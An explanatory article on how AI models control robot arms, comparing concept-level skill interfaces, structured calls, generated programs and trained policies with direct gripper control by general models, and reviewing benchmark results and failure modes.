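# Controlling a Robot through Concepts or through Movements: Benefits, Limits and Failure Modes

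## What is a concept-level interface to a robot?

People state their goals for a robot arm in words, and several programs usually share the work of turning those words into currents in its motors. One of these programs, the *high-level agent*, interprets the goal and decides what the robot should do next. Today it is often a large AI model that takes in text and camera images. Its *action interface* consists of the commands it can issue and the feedback it receives. In a *concept-level interface*, those commands name things to achieve, such as `pick(mug)`, and other software works out the movement. Under *direct control*, the agent itself chooses each movement target, such as a point in space for the gripper.

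An agent that can only issue `pick(mug)` doesn't need to know how to close a gripper around a handle, but it also can't try a different grip when the usual one fails. An agent that positions the gripper itself can try other grips, but it can also make many more kinds of mistakes. Robot builders have mostly used language models for planning, but since September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI, has controlled robot arms directly without robot-specific training.

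### From a sentence to a motor

Suppose a two-armed robot is standing at a table with a mug on it, and a wine bottle is on a shelf within reach. Someone asks the robot to put the mug beside the bottle. The request can pass through six layers on its way to the motors.

| Layer | A command at this layer | Typical rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken goal | "Put the mug on the shelf beside the wine bottle" | once per task |
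| Named skill | `pick(mug)`, then `place(mug, shelf, beside=bottle)` | one every several seconds |
| Program over primitives | `p = free_spot(left_of=bottle)`; `move_straight(to=p)`; `open_gripper()` | one program per task or step; a primitive every second or so |
| End-effector target | right gripper to x = 0.42 m, y = −0.15 m, z = 1.20 m, pitch 90°, gripper 0 | about one per second of motion |
| Joint target | six angles for the right arm, in radians: 0.31, 1.12, 0.87, … | 25 to 200 per second |
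| Actuator command | a current or torque for each motor | about 1,000 per second |

A *skill* is a named, reusable behaviour that runs for several seconds and then reports back. *Primitives* are the smaller operations that make up skills, such as solving for joint angles or moving in a straight line. The *end effector* is the device at the end of the arm, here a gripper, and an *end-effector target* (or waypoint) specifies its position, orientation and opening. The coordinates in the table are illustrative, but they follow the format that *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used to test GPT-6 Astra on a simulated two-armed robot. Positions are in metres, angles are measured relative to a gripper pointing straight down, and the opening ranges from 0 (closed) to 1 (open). Many robots do not have all of these layers.

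The faster rates come from particular machines. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, software converts each gripper target into a path for the joints and plays it back at 25 steps a second. According to the manufacturer's own figures in *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure's walking robot uses 200 joint targets a second, and a layer beneath that handles balance and contact runs at 1,000 cycles a second. For end-effector targets, *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) let the arm move for at most 20 control steps, about 0.8 seconds, before the model received new images and chose again. That time excludes the model's computing time between motions, and the paper reports what an episode costs in money but not how long it lasts. The rates for skills and primitives are rough estimates based on how long an arm takes to lift a mug.

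*Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) describes a common pattern in which a slow layer makes complicated logical decisions, a middle layer plans trajectories and a fast layer keeps the machine on the trajectory. The layers run at different rates because the fast layer has to react to disturbances as they happen, which leaves time only for simple calculations. The paper's example is the Apollo spacecraft, where the guidance software sent a reference trajectory to the control software and received the tracking error back, without either depending on how the other worked internally.

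An abstract command must go through two steps before a robot can carry it out. The first is *grounding*, in which a person or program links the word "mug" to one particular object in the camera image and "beside the bottle" to one particular patch of free shelf. Cao and Lee (2023) use the term more broadly in *Ground Manipulator Primitive Tasks to Executable Actions using Large Language Models*, for the whole link between language and low-level control. The second step is *refinement*, which turns the abstract command into a concrete movement that the body can perform, with a grip that holds the mug and a path that keeps the forearm clear of the bottle. A system can ground a command correctly and still fail at refinement if it picks a good spot on the shelf that the arm cannot reach without hitting the bottle.

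Matni and colleagues give a compact mathematical version of what the top layer knows. The physical state of the robot and its surroundings is a point $x$ in a continuous space $\mathcal{X}$. The decision layer does not work with $x$. It works with a partition $\mathcal{S}$ of that space into cells, and knows only which cell $s$ contains $x$. A labelling function $L$ assigns to each state the set of statements that are true in it, such as "the mug is on the shelf". Ideally

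$$L(x) = L(y) \quad \text{for all } x, y \in s,$$

so that every state within a cell is equivalent for the purposes of the task. In their example of a small wheeled robot in a square room, the cells form a 14 by 14 grid and the robot's abstract actions are one square up, down, left or right, or staying put.

The condition can fail when the partition is coarse. For example, the cell "mug on the left half of the shelf" contains states in which the mug stands free and others in which it leans on the bottle, and a planner that works with cells cannot distinguish them. An *abstraction leak* occurs when such a hidden detail decides the outcome.

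### How direct is direct control?

A network can also learn the step from words to movement. A *vision-language-action policy*, or VLA policy, is a network, trained on robot data, that maps images and an instruction to movements. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, traces the idea to two Google models from 2023. PaLM-E produced English commands such as "move the blue block to the left", which a smaller model was meant to translate into movement. Its successor, RT-2, dropped the smaller model and output eight numbers at a time, including a position, a rotation and how far to open the gripper. After the arm moved a few inches, RT-2 received a new image, and this cycle might repeat dozens of times for one task. To train RT-2, Google had people steer 13 robots by remote control through more than 130,000 tasks over 17 months.

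When a language model sends "pick up the mug" to a VLA policy, the language model is using a concept-level interface, while the VLA policy chooses the movements. Whether a robot counts as concept-driven therefore depends on which of its internal interfaces one looks at. Some interfaces carry neither movements nor concepts that a person could read. For example, Zhang and colleagues note that Figure's earlier Helix system passed a list of numbers with no fixed verbal meaning from a slow model to a fast one.

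In current papers on general models, "direct" control nearly always means that the model sets targets for the end effector. The *harness* is the software that gives the model observations, accepts its commands and carries them out. Zhang and colleagues' harness has a single motion command, `move_eef`, which takes target values for the grippers. It also shows the model the angles of all twelve arm joints but labels them "not commandable", and a planner computes the joint path. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same harness. In its "Direct" condition, the model also gives gripper targets, which run for one to five control steps before the next observation. The model does not choose joint angles or motor currents in either setup.

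In one exception, Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra play a simulated piano with two robot hands by writing a program that output 45 joint commands every 0.05 seconds. Even then, the model wrote the controller, tried it in simulation and revised it, rather than choosing each movement as the hands played.

The difference between concepts and movements is one of degree. Both `pick(mug)` and `move_eef` hide the joint path, but `pick(mug)` also hides where the gripper approaches from, which part of the mug it grips and how far it lifts. Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave the model no `pick` or `place` command because these "would solve part of the task outside the model". By that standard, a path planner also solves part of the task, but they accept it because converting a movement into a joint path is geometry and involves no learned policy. That is a sensible place to draw the line,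 though another team could draw it one layer lower.

Commands also differ in what they specify, not just in how detailed they are. Cao and Lee asked language models for set-points that combine motion and force. To drive in a screw, for example, the robot is told to turn at 5 radians per second about the vertical axis while pressing down with 5 newtons. A list of gripper positions cannot specify this force. Given five worked examples, GPT-4 produced specifications that met Cao and Lee's criteria for 25 of 30 such tasks. Without examples, it met them for none. The model also had to choose the right kind of command, and one of its errors was to choose force control for pushing a straw through a cup lid, where there is almost nothing to press against and the command should have been a position.

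### Shakey, Brooks and the three layers

Commands that name things to achieve are about as old as mobile robots. Researchers at SRI in California worked on Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera, from 1966 to 1972. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) collects the project's technical reports, which describe five levels of control. The lowest was the vehicle with its radio links. Above it were low-level actions such as ROLL and TURN, then intermediate-level actions such as PUSH and GO TO. A planner named STRIPS arranged these intermediate actions into a sequence of pre-programmed actions (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972), and an executive program, PLANEX, started and monitored them. The Shakey team found that error recovery was perhaps the hardest part of the design. Errors mostly arose in low-level routines that were too primitive to handle them, and passing error messages up through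 several levels would have overloaded the top one. The team instead had each routine record new information in a shared model of the world, which the calling routine checked before its next step. For example, the routine for moving to an adjacent room first checked that the robot was in the room it was supposed to leave. If not, the routine did nothing and returned control to the routine that had called it.

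Rodney Brooks of MIT thought the whole division was a mistake. *Planning Is Just a Way of Avoiding Figuring Out What to Do* (Brooks, 1987) illustrates his argument with one command, MOVE from A to B. A classical planner treats it as a single step between named places. On a real robot, another planner has to find a collision-free path. Below that, some robots plan how to accelerate the motors, and one could imagine yet another planner for currents and voltages. Designers always stop at some level and hand over to a program that does the right thing. Brooks held that the choice of level is arbitrary and that any planner is "simply an abstraction barrier". He wanted tight feedback loops between sensing and action instead. For example, to fit a peg into a hole, a robot can tilt the peg and press it against the surface with a suitable force. The peg then slides until its corner drops into the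 hole, so the robot doesn't need the hole's exact position.

Brooks's observation about arbitrary levels still holds, and it applies to every row of the table above. His forecast that planners would become unnecessary has held up less well. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, credits robots built on Brooks's principles with early success at moving around without collisions, but points out that the most ambitious of them, a soda-can collector named Herbert, has no recorded flawless run of its complete task. Gat had designed a rival architecture, so he was not a neutral judge, but he reports that at least three groups, working more or less independently, arrived at the same compromise at about the same time. A *controller* runs fast feedback loops, a *deliberator* does the slow planning, and a *sequencer* between them picks which behaviour the controller should run next. The robot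 may change behaviour several times before the deliberator produces an answer. Gat also asked that skills "fail cognizantly", meaning that a skill should detect when it has failed so that a higher layer can respond. Cao and Lee (2023) found that most robot systems had kept the layers, and that engineers still had to write the libraries of intermediate actions by hand, which kept the libraries small.

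### What an interface fixes

An action interface determines which commands exist, what carries them out and what information the agent receives afterwards. With `move_eef`, the model can set any of 14 numbers, seven for each arm, within fixed bounds. Each gripper's height must be between 0.7 and 1.565 metres, so if the wine bottle stood on a shelf at 1.8 metres, no sequence of commands could bring the mug to it. A concept-level interface is limited by which actions its author wrote. If these include `pick` and `place` but no action for pushing, an agent that needs to move the bottle aside has to pick it up.

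The component that carries out a command can also introduce errors. Wang and colleagues noticed that the path planner in their harness sometimes returned an unstable plan, which made the arm move in a large, clearly unreasonable way even though the target may have been sensible. In the original harness, the model received no new image until the motion was over. Wang and colleagues introduced the cap of 20 control steps to cut such motions short and give the model a chance to correct them, though the planner itself remains as unreliable as before.

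The harness of Zhang and colleagues gives the model feedback in stages. A target outside the bounds produces an error message and no movement. If the target is valid, the model receives a notice that the harness has accepted it, along with the planned duration. After the motion, it receives new images and the gripper's distance from the target, for example 20 millimetres. This distance doesn't show whether the gripper still holds the mug, so the model has to check the images in case the mug slipped out on the way. An agent that called `place(mug, shelf, beside=bottle)` may get back only "done". Depending on how the skill is written, that may mean it checked the shelf for the mug or only that the arm stopped moving. The Shakey reports warned programmers about a similar ambiguity, since an action counted as settled once it had ended, even if it was a ROLL that ended because the robot had bumped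 into something.

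## How does a command in words, skills or code become movement?

A language model can direct the software that moves a robot's arm by choosing a skill from a fixed list, filling in a structured call and waiting for a report, writing a program, or sending an instruction to a policy trained on robot data. Robots often combine these methods. For example, HoloAgent-0, a 2026 system, uses structured calls, but its `pick` call runs a trained policy.

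### Choosing from a list of skills

A language model given the request "I spilled my drink, can you help?" may suggest a vacuum cleaner, even if the room has none or the robot can't use one. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a kitchen robot system that addressed this problem by restricting its language model to a list of skills. Each skill had a short label, such as "pick up the sponge", and a trained policy that moved the arm and the wheeled base.

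SayCan uses two numbers to choose each step. The first is the probability $p(\ell_\pi \mid i)$ that the language model assigns to the label $\ell_\pi$ of skill $\pi$ as the next step for instruction $i$. The second is the probability $p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)$ of successful completion, $c_\pi$, if the robot starts the skill in its present state $s$. From the set of skills $\Pi$, the robot runs the one with the highest product:

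$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)\, p(\ell_\pi \mid i)$$

The product makes sense if a skill that succeeds moves the task forward with the probability that the language model gave it, and a skill that fails leaves the task where it was. The second assumption is generous, since a failed grasp can knock over the wine bottle and leave the robot worse off.

The chance of success comes from a *value function*, a network that predicts from the camera image how much reward a policy will collect. Ahn and colleagues set the reward at 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one, so the predicted reward estimates the probability of success. They trained the value functions by reinforcement learning, but policies that imitated human demonstrations performed the skills better, so a skill's value function could be trained by a different method than the policy that carried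 it out.

The table shows the rule applied, with invented scores, to the request to put the mug on the shelf beside the wine bottle. In this example, the mug is on a table and both grippers are empty.

| Skill | Usefulness, from the language model | Chance of success, from the value function | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pick up the mug" | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.280 |
| "put the mug on the shelf" | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.028 |
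| "pick up the wine bottle" | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.070 |

The language model gives its highest score to "put the mug on the shelf", the label that most resembles the request. But that skill will almost certainly fail while the robot's grippers are empty, so the robot picks up the mug first. SayCan then adds "pick up the mug" to the plan in the model's prompt and scores the whole list again. Now that the robot is holding the mug, "put the mug on the shelf" might score 0.80 for usefulness and 0.75 for success. Their product, 0.60, is easily the highest on the list, so the robot performs that skill next. The cycle ends when "done" gets the highest score.

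Now suppose someone takes the mug away before the first step, and the chance of success for both mug skills drops to 0.02. The products become 0.007, 0.011 and 0.070, so the robot reaches for the wine bottle, which nobody asked it to move. Because the rule only compares skills with one another, the robot always carries out some skill unless "done" scores higher or a programmer adds a minimum score.

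Ahn and colleagues defined 551 skills and tested the robot on 101 instructions. In the mock kitchen where the robot had learned its skills, human raters judged 84% of the plans correct and 74% of the tasks completed. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the value functions, the language model produced correct plans only 67% of the time in the mock kitchen. The value functions helped most on instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and its surroundings, such as a half-finished delivery. They raised the share of correct plans for these instructions from 18% to 64%, though the test included only 11 of them. About two thirds of SayCan's errors came from the language model. On long tasks, for example, it often stopped after bringing one of two objects.

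The newer systems described below let the model write the call itself, and they rely on preconditions and status reports to tie it to the scene. The idea of estimating success before acting is still used one level down, for movements. In *EmbodiedSkills* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a VLA policy proposes five movements from the same image. Three separately trained networks predict how each movement would change the scene and score the result. The system combines the scores, accounting for how much the networks disagree, and runs one of the five movements. This raised success slightly on three sets of simulated tasks, from 76.3% to 78.6%, from 33.9% to 36.8% and from 77.1% to 77.9%. The system can only choose among the policy's own proposals, so it can't help when all five are bad.

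### Structured calls and status reports

SayCan's language model learned little about how a step had gone. The system added each skill's label to the plan after running it, whether or not the skill had worked, and only the value functions could pick up the difference. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HoloAgent-0*, make the report part of the interface. Their system runs several kinds of robot through calls such as `move_to(room=kitchen)` and `pick(object=mug)`. A call to pick up the mug goes through these steps:

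1. A program called Embodied AgentOS uses a language model to split the request into a graph of skill calls. Each call has a name, typed parameters, preconditions, a target and an expected effect. Because the parameters have types, software can reject a call such as `pick(object=kitchen)` before anything moves.
2. AgentOS looks up the mug in a stored 3D map and ties the call to one particular object there.
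3. When the preconditions hold, for example that the gripper is empty, a scheduler sends the call to the robot through ROS 2, a common messaging system for robots.
4. HoloBrain, a VLA policy, receives the call together with the current images and what the map holds about the mug. It outputs movements for the arm and gripper.
5. During the movement, HoloBrain sends back status messages. They can report progress, confidence, the kind of failure and whether the robot can recover. A message might read `failure=grasp, confidence=0.8, recoverable=yes` (the values are invented).
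6. AgentOS compares the outcome with the expected effect, here that the gripper holds the mug. It then continues, tries again, asks the user a question, corrects the map or makes a new plan.

The possible failures in step 5 include a missing object, an object that has moved, a pose out of reach and a risk of collision. Each calls for a different response. For example, the robot needs to look again if the mug has moved, or stand somewhere else if the mug is out of reach. An agent told only that the step "failed" would have to guess which response is needed.

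Calls in the same format can run very different programs. For `find(mug)`, a navigation program first compares "mug" with stored image features for rooms, views and objects. This is fast but can return a similar-looking cup, so a vision-language model then checks the view. If it doesn't find the mug there, the robot turns to collect more images and searches again. Walking commands go to a separate controller that keeps a humanoid balanced. A programmer can replace any of these parts without changing the calls.

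A skill can also work without a trained policy. *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulator for household robots, gives five robot bodies the same set of skills. When a robot has to pick up an object, a path planner finds a route wide enough for its body, and a second program calculates where the robot can stand and which joint angles bring its hand to one of the grasp points marked on the object. Both programs use only geometry. The simulated robots then simply move along the computed path, and *HomeLoop* leaves low-level control to future work. Tests with these skills can therefore show whether an agent plans well, but they give little evidence of whether a real hand would keep hold of the object.

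The robot can report a failure only if some part of it has detected the failure first. HoloAgent-0 has a separate `verify` skill that checks a target in new images, which helps when the arm's own report is wrong. Zhou and colleagues measured mapping and navigation, but for manipulation and recovery they offer demonstrations without success rates. How often the status reports match what happened is still unknown.

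### Does the robot still need a trained policy in the middle?

In a common design for humanoids, a vision-language model interprets the request, a VLA policy turns it into motion commands, and a fast controller coordinates the body. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the VLA policy and connects GPT-6 Astra directly to a library of five skills on a Unitree G1, a small humanoid robot. The skills are navigating, picking, placing, opening a drawer and picking something out of a drawer.

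Each skill takes a different kind of target. For `pick`, Astra selects an object in the image from the robot's own camera. For `place`, it selects a 3D point where the hand should let go, and for navigation, a location on a map. To open a drawer, the robot uses its camera to line up with the handle, hooks the handle with its hand and walks backwards. Astra decides what to do and where, and a gaming laptop computes how the arm moves, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf*.

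The robot first explores the kitchen, with Astra choosing where to look. Astra then builds a simulated copy of the room from the camera images and laser scans, so the agent can refer to things that are out of view. In one task, a person asked for medicine without saying where it was. The system found the drawer in its stored images, opened it with the right hand, handed over the medicine, and threw away a carton with the left.

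HomeBody handles failure at two levels. If the hand closes on nothing, the skill tries a different grip or the robot repositions itself, without involving Astra. If that fails, the skill reports the problem and Astra changes the plan. This follows the old advice from Gat's three-layer work that a skill should detect its own failure, and it reserves slow calls to a large model for cases that need a new decision.

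Huh and colleagues collected no training data in the kitchen and trained no additional policy, but their design shifts work from collecting robot data to writing skills. They show that a current model can run household tasks through hand-built skills, though they demonstrate only two tasks in one laboratory kitchen and give no success rates on their project page. Berliner Zeitung reports long pauses while Astra computes in the cloud and finger motors that overheat in longer use. The video of the robot reaching into the drawer runs at up to 14 times real speed.

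Slow models also change what a skill has to do. *HITCH* (2026), which also uses a Unitree G1, points out that a VLA policy receives a new image after each short burst of movement and can then correct itself. A vision-language model takes seconds for each turn and gets no new image until its command finishes. If it had to judge the mug's position from the image alone, it would need several turns of moving, looking and adjusting. *HITCH* therefore gives the agent a way to measure positions before it acts, and a whole-body controller that reaches them accurately.

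### Programs that call smaller functions

If someone asks a robot with a fixed list of skills to move a drinks can a bit to the right, a planner may produce the step "move a bit right". The robot can carry out that step only if a programmer has already supplied a skill for exactly that. In *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), the language model instead writes a short Python program that finds the can, grips it, reads the gripper's position, moves the gripper 10 centimetres to the right and lets go.

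Their prompt contains import lines that name the available functions, followed by examples in which an instruction appears as a comment with suitable code beneath it. The new instruction comes last, also as a comment, and the model continues with code. Some functions handle perception, such as `get_pos('red block')`, which uses an object detector to find the block and returns its coordinates. Others move the robot. For the mug, such a program might look like this:

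```
mug    = locate("mug")
bottle = locate("wine bottle")
spot   = free_spot(beside=bottle, gap=0.05)

if spot is None:
    say("There is no room beside the bottle.")
else:
    for grip in possible_grips(mug):
        if not reachable(grip):
            continue
        move_to(grip)
        close_gripper()
        lift(0.10)
        if holding("mug"):
            move_to(above(spot))
            move_straight(to=spot)
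            open_gripper()
            break
        open_gripper()
```

Unlike a single skill label, this pseudocode sets a gap of 5 centimetres, tries a second grip if the first fails, and gives a reason if the shelf is full. A loop can also tie movement to perception. In an example from Liang and colleagues, the robot moves right until its detector finds an apple. The model also has to turn vague words into numbers, so "faster" changes a speed command from 0.1 to 0.2. Such numbers are guesses based on the code and text in the model's training data, and a speed that is reasonable for a banana may be too high for a full mug.

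If the program calls a function that doesn't exist, the system can have the model write it. Software scans the code for undefined names, asks the model to define each one, and then scans the new definitions too. A descriptive name can be enough for the model to write the function. From `get_obj_bbox_area`, it produced a function that fetches the corners of the box around an object and multiplies the box's width by its height. This works for arithmetic and logic, but a new function can't give the robot a sensor or a movement that the existing functions don't provide.

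Before running a program, Liang and colleagues check that it contains no import statements, no special names that begin with two underscores and no calls to `exec` or `eval`, which run text as code. These checks limit what the program can do to the computer but not where it can move the arm, so limits on movement have to come from the functions the program calls or from a layer beneath them.

The language model plays no part while the program is running. If the mug slips out of the gripper on the way to the shelf, the program above still moves to the shelf and opens the empty gripper, because it checks the grip only after lifting. It also ends without any message if every grip fails. A better program would handle both failures, but the model has to include the code for this before the robot starts moving.

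*ALRM* (Gaboardi dos Santos, Khadraoui and colleagues, 2026) compared writing programs with making step-by-step calls. A planner breaks a request into small subtasks, and a second model carries out each one with the same eight functions, including `pick`, `place` and `get_pose`. In one mode, this model usually makes a single call and receives the result before making the next. In the other, it writes a program for the whole subtask. Programs need fewer model calls and run faster, but an error in the code can ruin the subtask. With single calls, the model can fix a small mistake, such as a wrong object name, before going on.

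The best model in those tests, Claude 4.1 Opus, did about equally well with single calls (93.5% of tasks) and programs (92.6%). The tasks were simple simulated pick-and-place jobs, and the simulator supplied the object positions, so neither mode had to find objects in camera images. The survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) calls this link to the physical world the main bottleneck for robot code, because programs work with discrete symbols while contact and calibration errors are continuous and partly random.

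Systems developed since the one-shot programs of 2022 can return results to the model. In ALRM, the planner receives a log of what the program did before choosing the next subtask. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), another survey, describes Code-BT, which converts generated programs into behaviour trees, a standard robot control structure that arranges actions and checks in branches. The tree constrains what the program can do, and feedback during the run can lead to a revised program.

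Models have also begun to write the control code itself. *BiGym 2.0* (2026) has an agent write one file, `policy.py`, that controls a simulated Unitree G1 in household tasks such as opening a drawer. The agent can use standard libraries for mathematics and image processing. The finished program runs without the agent on 100 hidden variations of the task. Although the agent still works in code, this is far from a concept-level interface. On most tasks, each action consists of 20 numbers.

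In a November 2026 test by the firm Artificial Analysis, nine models wrote and ran code for the same kind of simulated humanoid, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that all nine got full marks for walking through a warehouse. But across 90 dishwasher trials they placed only five dishes in the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. The gap is probably largely because walking relied on a finished controller, while grasping depended more on the code the models wrote.

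Letting the model send several commands at once can also save a lot of waiting. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by RoboCurve in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. With the original controls, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. RoboCurve then added tools that let Astra change the speed of movements and queue commands without a new model response for each one. With these tools, Astra succeeded in all 10 attempts and took a median of 4 minutes, and the average computing cost per attempt fell from $164 to $13. Ten attempts per version are too few to estimate the success rates precisely, but the savings in time and money are large.

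### Sentences to a trained policy

A trained policy can also take its commands as ordinary sentences. In Physical Intelligence's Hi Robot (2025), a vision-language model takes the user's request and the camera images and produces a short instruction such as "pick up the mug". A VLA policy then turns that instruction and the images into movements. The first model produces a new instruction about once a second, or sooner if the user speaks. If someone calls out "not that one", the next instruction can name a different mug while the arm is still moving.

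Google DeepMind's RT-H (2024) uses much smaller steps. Its network first predicts a phrase for the next movement, such as "move arm forward", and then predicts the movement with that phrase as an additional input. A person can replace the phrase with "move arm left" to correct the robot without steering it by remote control. The corrections can also serve as new training data. A person can't learn much about the goal from such a phrase, but can check it directly against what the arm is doing.

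Later policies put both steps into one network. Zhou and colleagues cite π0.5, a policy from Physical Intelligence that first predicts a subtask in words, which a person can still read, and then predicts the continuous movement.

A detail in a command changes the robot's movement only if the policy has learned to respond to it. "Pick up the mug by the handle" may produce the same grip as "pick up the mug" if the training data never connected the word "handle" with a way of gripping. *In-Context VLA* (2026) tests a two-armed AgiBot G1 robot with sentences that each name the arm to use, the object to move and the compartment where it should go. The policy still has to find the object and the compartment in the image and choose the grip and the path.

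When a typed call contains `arm=left`, software can check whether the value is permitted, and the motion planner will then use the left arm. In contrast, a policy given the instruction "use the left arm" has only learned to use it most of the time.

### A list of numbers, or a call near contact

In Figure's Helix (2025), a slow network passes a vector, a list of numbers, to a fast one. The slow network, a vision-language model, computes the vector from the user's request and the images seven to nine times a second. The fast network combines the vector with new images and outputs 200 targets a second for the upper body. Figure trained the two networks together, using errors in the movements to also adjust how the slow network computed the vector.

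A vector can carry fine differences in position or timing that are awkward to put into words, as long as they helped the faster network during training. With a sentence, the slower network has to pick a word, and the faster one has to work out the details again from the images. But nobody can tell by looking at the vector whether it refers to the mug or the bottle. The vector also ties the two networks together, because a different vision-language model would produce numbers that the faster network had never learned to use. HomeBody, in contrast, can swap in another vision-language model because its skills accept readable targets.

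Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports Figure's results for Helix 2.5, a later version of Helix, in 30 unfamiliar homes. Figure says that training on recordings of human behaviour raised the share of fully completed tasks from 9% to 56%, but the results haven't been independently reviewed. The comparison varied the training data and not the link between the networks, so it doesn't show whether linking them with a vector works better than with sentences.

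In Harness VLA, the agent calls a frozen VLA policy, one with fixed weights, only when the gripper is near contact with the object. For the mug, a path planner could bring the gripper to within a few centimetres of the handle, the policy could close the fingers around it, and the agent could then take over again to move the mug to the shelf. Planners handle movement through free space well because it is a geometric problem. The last few centimetres depend on friction and small errors in position, and training on robot data helps most there. The agent has to hand over at the right moment, however, and a gripper that arrives at an unusual angle may put the policy in a situation its training never covered.

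### What a person can read and correct

A rough calculation shows how much these commands differ in detail. Choosing one of SayCan's 551 skills conveys at most $\log_2 551 \approx 9.1$ bits. The `move_eef` command from the Astra tests sets 14 numbers. Even if each number had only 100 distinguishable values, one command would convey $14 \times \log_2 100 \approx 93$ bits. A program can be any length. An agent that sets 14 numbers badly is worse off than one that picks the right skill, so extra detail only helps if the agent can fill it in correctly.

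| Command | What it can specify | When the agent can next change course | What a person can read | How a person can step in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill from a list | One of the listed skills | When the skill ends | The label and both scores | Change the list or the next choice |
| Structured call | A skill, its target and other declared parameters | When a status report arrives | The call, its conditions and the report | Correct the target or a parameter |
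| Program | Calculations, conditions and loops over available functions | When the program ends or returns a result | Each step, down to the functions it calls | Edit the code before it runs |
| Sentence to a trained policy | Anything the policy has learned to follow | About once a second in Hi Robot | The sentence, but not the movement it will produce | Replace the sentence during the movement |
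| Learned vector | Anything the two networks learned to pass on | Several times a second in Helix | Only the original request | Change the request or stop the robot |

A person can understand a command and still be unable to predict the robot's movement from it. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for opening and closing drawers to SayCan, all the plans for 21 new requests were correct, but the robot completed only 33% of the tasks because its movements failed. On the 15 most plainly worded instructions in the real kitchen, 93% of the plans were correct, but only 47% of the tasks succeeded.

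Programs show more of the steps, so a careful reader of the mug program could notice the missing check before the robot moves. Reading it takes time and some knowledge of Python, and it doesn't show what happens inside `move_to`. Status reports help someone who wants to know afterwards why the mug is still on the table. Someone standing beside a moving robot can correct a sentence more easily than code. In Hi Robot or RT-H, they can say what is wrong and the arm can change direction during the movement. If a Helix robot reaches for the wrong mug, they can rephrase the request or stop the robot, but there is no instruction between its two networks for them to correct.

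## What happens when a general model chooses the movements itself?

In the RoboProbe study of September 2026, Zhang and colleagues had a language model choose every gripper position itself, with no skills or trained policy to use. GPT-6 Astra completed 22.48% of the simulated trials, a higher share than any of 40 policies trained on robot data. On real arms, some of Astra's commands damaged equipment.

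### One turn of the control loop

Each trial begins with a written description of the robot, including the height of the table and the reach of the arms. The model also receives the instruction, a short explanation of the task and the benchmark's scoring rules. It then controls the robot in turns:

1. The model receives three colour images, one from a camera on the robot's head and one from each wrist. It also receives the current state of both arms.
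2. It replies with one `move_eef` call that lists only the values it wants to change, plus a short note on what it sees and why it is moving. If it considers the task lost, it can call `give_up` instead.
3. The harness plans a joint path and moves the arm, or returns an error message. After a movement, the next turn starts with new images and the gripper's remaining distance from its target.

To pick up the mug, the model has to use flat images to judge how far away it is, because the harness provides neither depth measurements nor object positions. It might move a gripper above the mug, look through the wrist camera, shift two centimetres to the left, go down, close the gripper and lift. If the gripper stays partly open after the model tells it to close fully, there is probably something between its fingers. In one trial, Astra checked the gripper's opening in this way, then lifted a pair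 of scissors by a few millimetres to check its grip.

The model receives the text of all earlier turns but only the two latest sets of images. A trial ends after at most 100 calls, or sooner if the robot hits the simulator's limit on total movement. A long reach counts more toward that limit than a small correction.

### A higher average than 40 trained policies

The tests used RoboDojo, a public benchmark with which several of the authors are affiliated. Astra attempted each of its 42 simulated tasks 50 times and succeeded in 472 of 2,100 trials, or 22.5%. DM0.5, the best of the trained policies, averaged 19.34%. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in 0.88% of trials with the same commands as Astra, and DeepSeek-Flash succeeded in 1.92% in a shorter test of 420 trials. All three models used the same path planner, so the planner can't explain why Astra's success rate was about 25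 times that of GPT-5.5.

Astra's lead over DM0.5 is less secure. The language models received the task explanation and scoring rules, while the trained policies' results came from the public leaderboard, where they had no such text. Zhang and colleagues also ran each model with only one random seed. The average hides large differences between types of task, too:

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Best trained policy for this type |
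|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 4.4% |
| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% | 17.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |

Astra did best when the hard part was working out what to do. It completed an equation in 40% of trials, a task that no trained policy ever solved. It also picked up the object named in the instruction in 42 of 50 trials. But it never inserted tubes into a rack, which the best trained policy did 59% of the time. In a mahjong task, Astra could identify the tile that matched its opponent's but failed all 50 trials, while the best trained policy succeeded in 90%. In a tower-building trial, it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one.

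Such failures could come from poor physical judgement or from the limits of the interface, and Zhang and colleagues point out that their tests can't separate the two. A model that sees only colour images may misjudge a distance by a few centimetres. Gripper positions also leave out force, which matters when a tube touches the edge of its hole. The harness is at least part of the problem, since *JustRUA* reports higher scores for Astra with a modified version.

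### Wrong images and reversed coordinates

Astra gets new images after every movement, so it has a chance to correct its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested this with eight pickup scenes that Astra had already solved. They distorted the images or the movements without telling Astra, and ran each scene once per condition.

| Change | Successes out of 8 |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Images upside down | 8 |
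| Images mirrored left to right | 6 |
| No head camera | 6 |
| Only the right wrist camera | 3 |
| Every movement shifted at random, by 10 cm on average | 3 |
| Signs of all position coordinates reversed | 4 |

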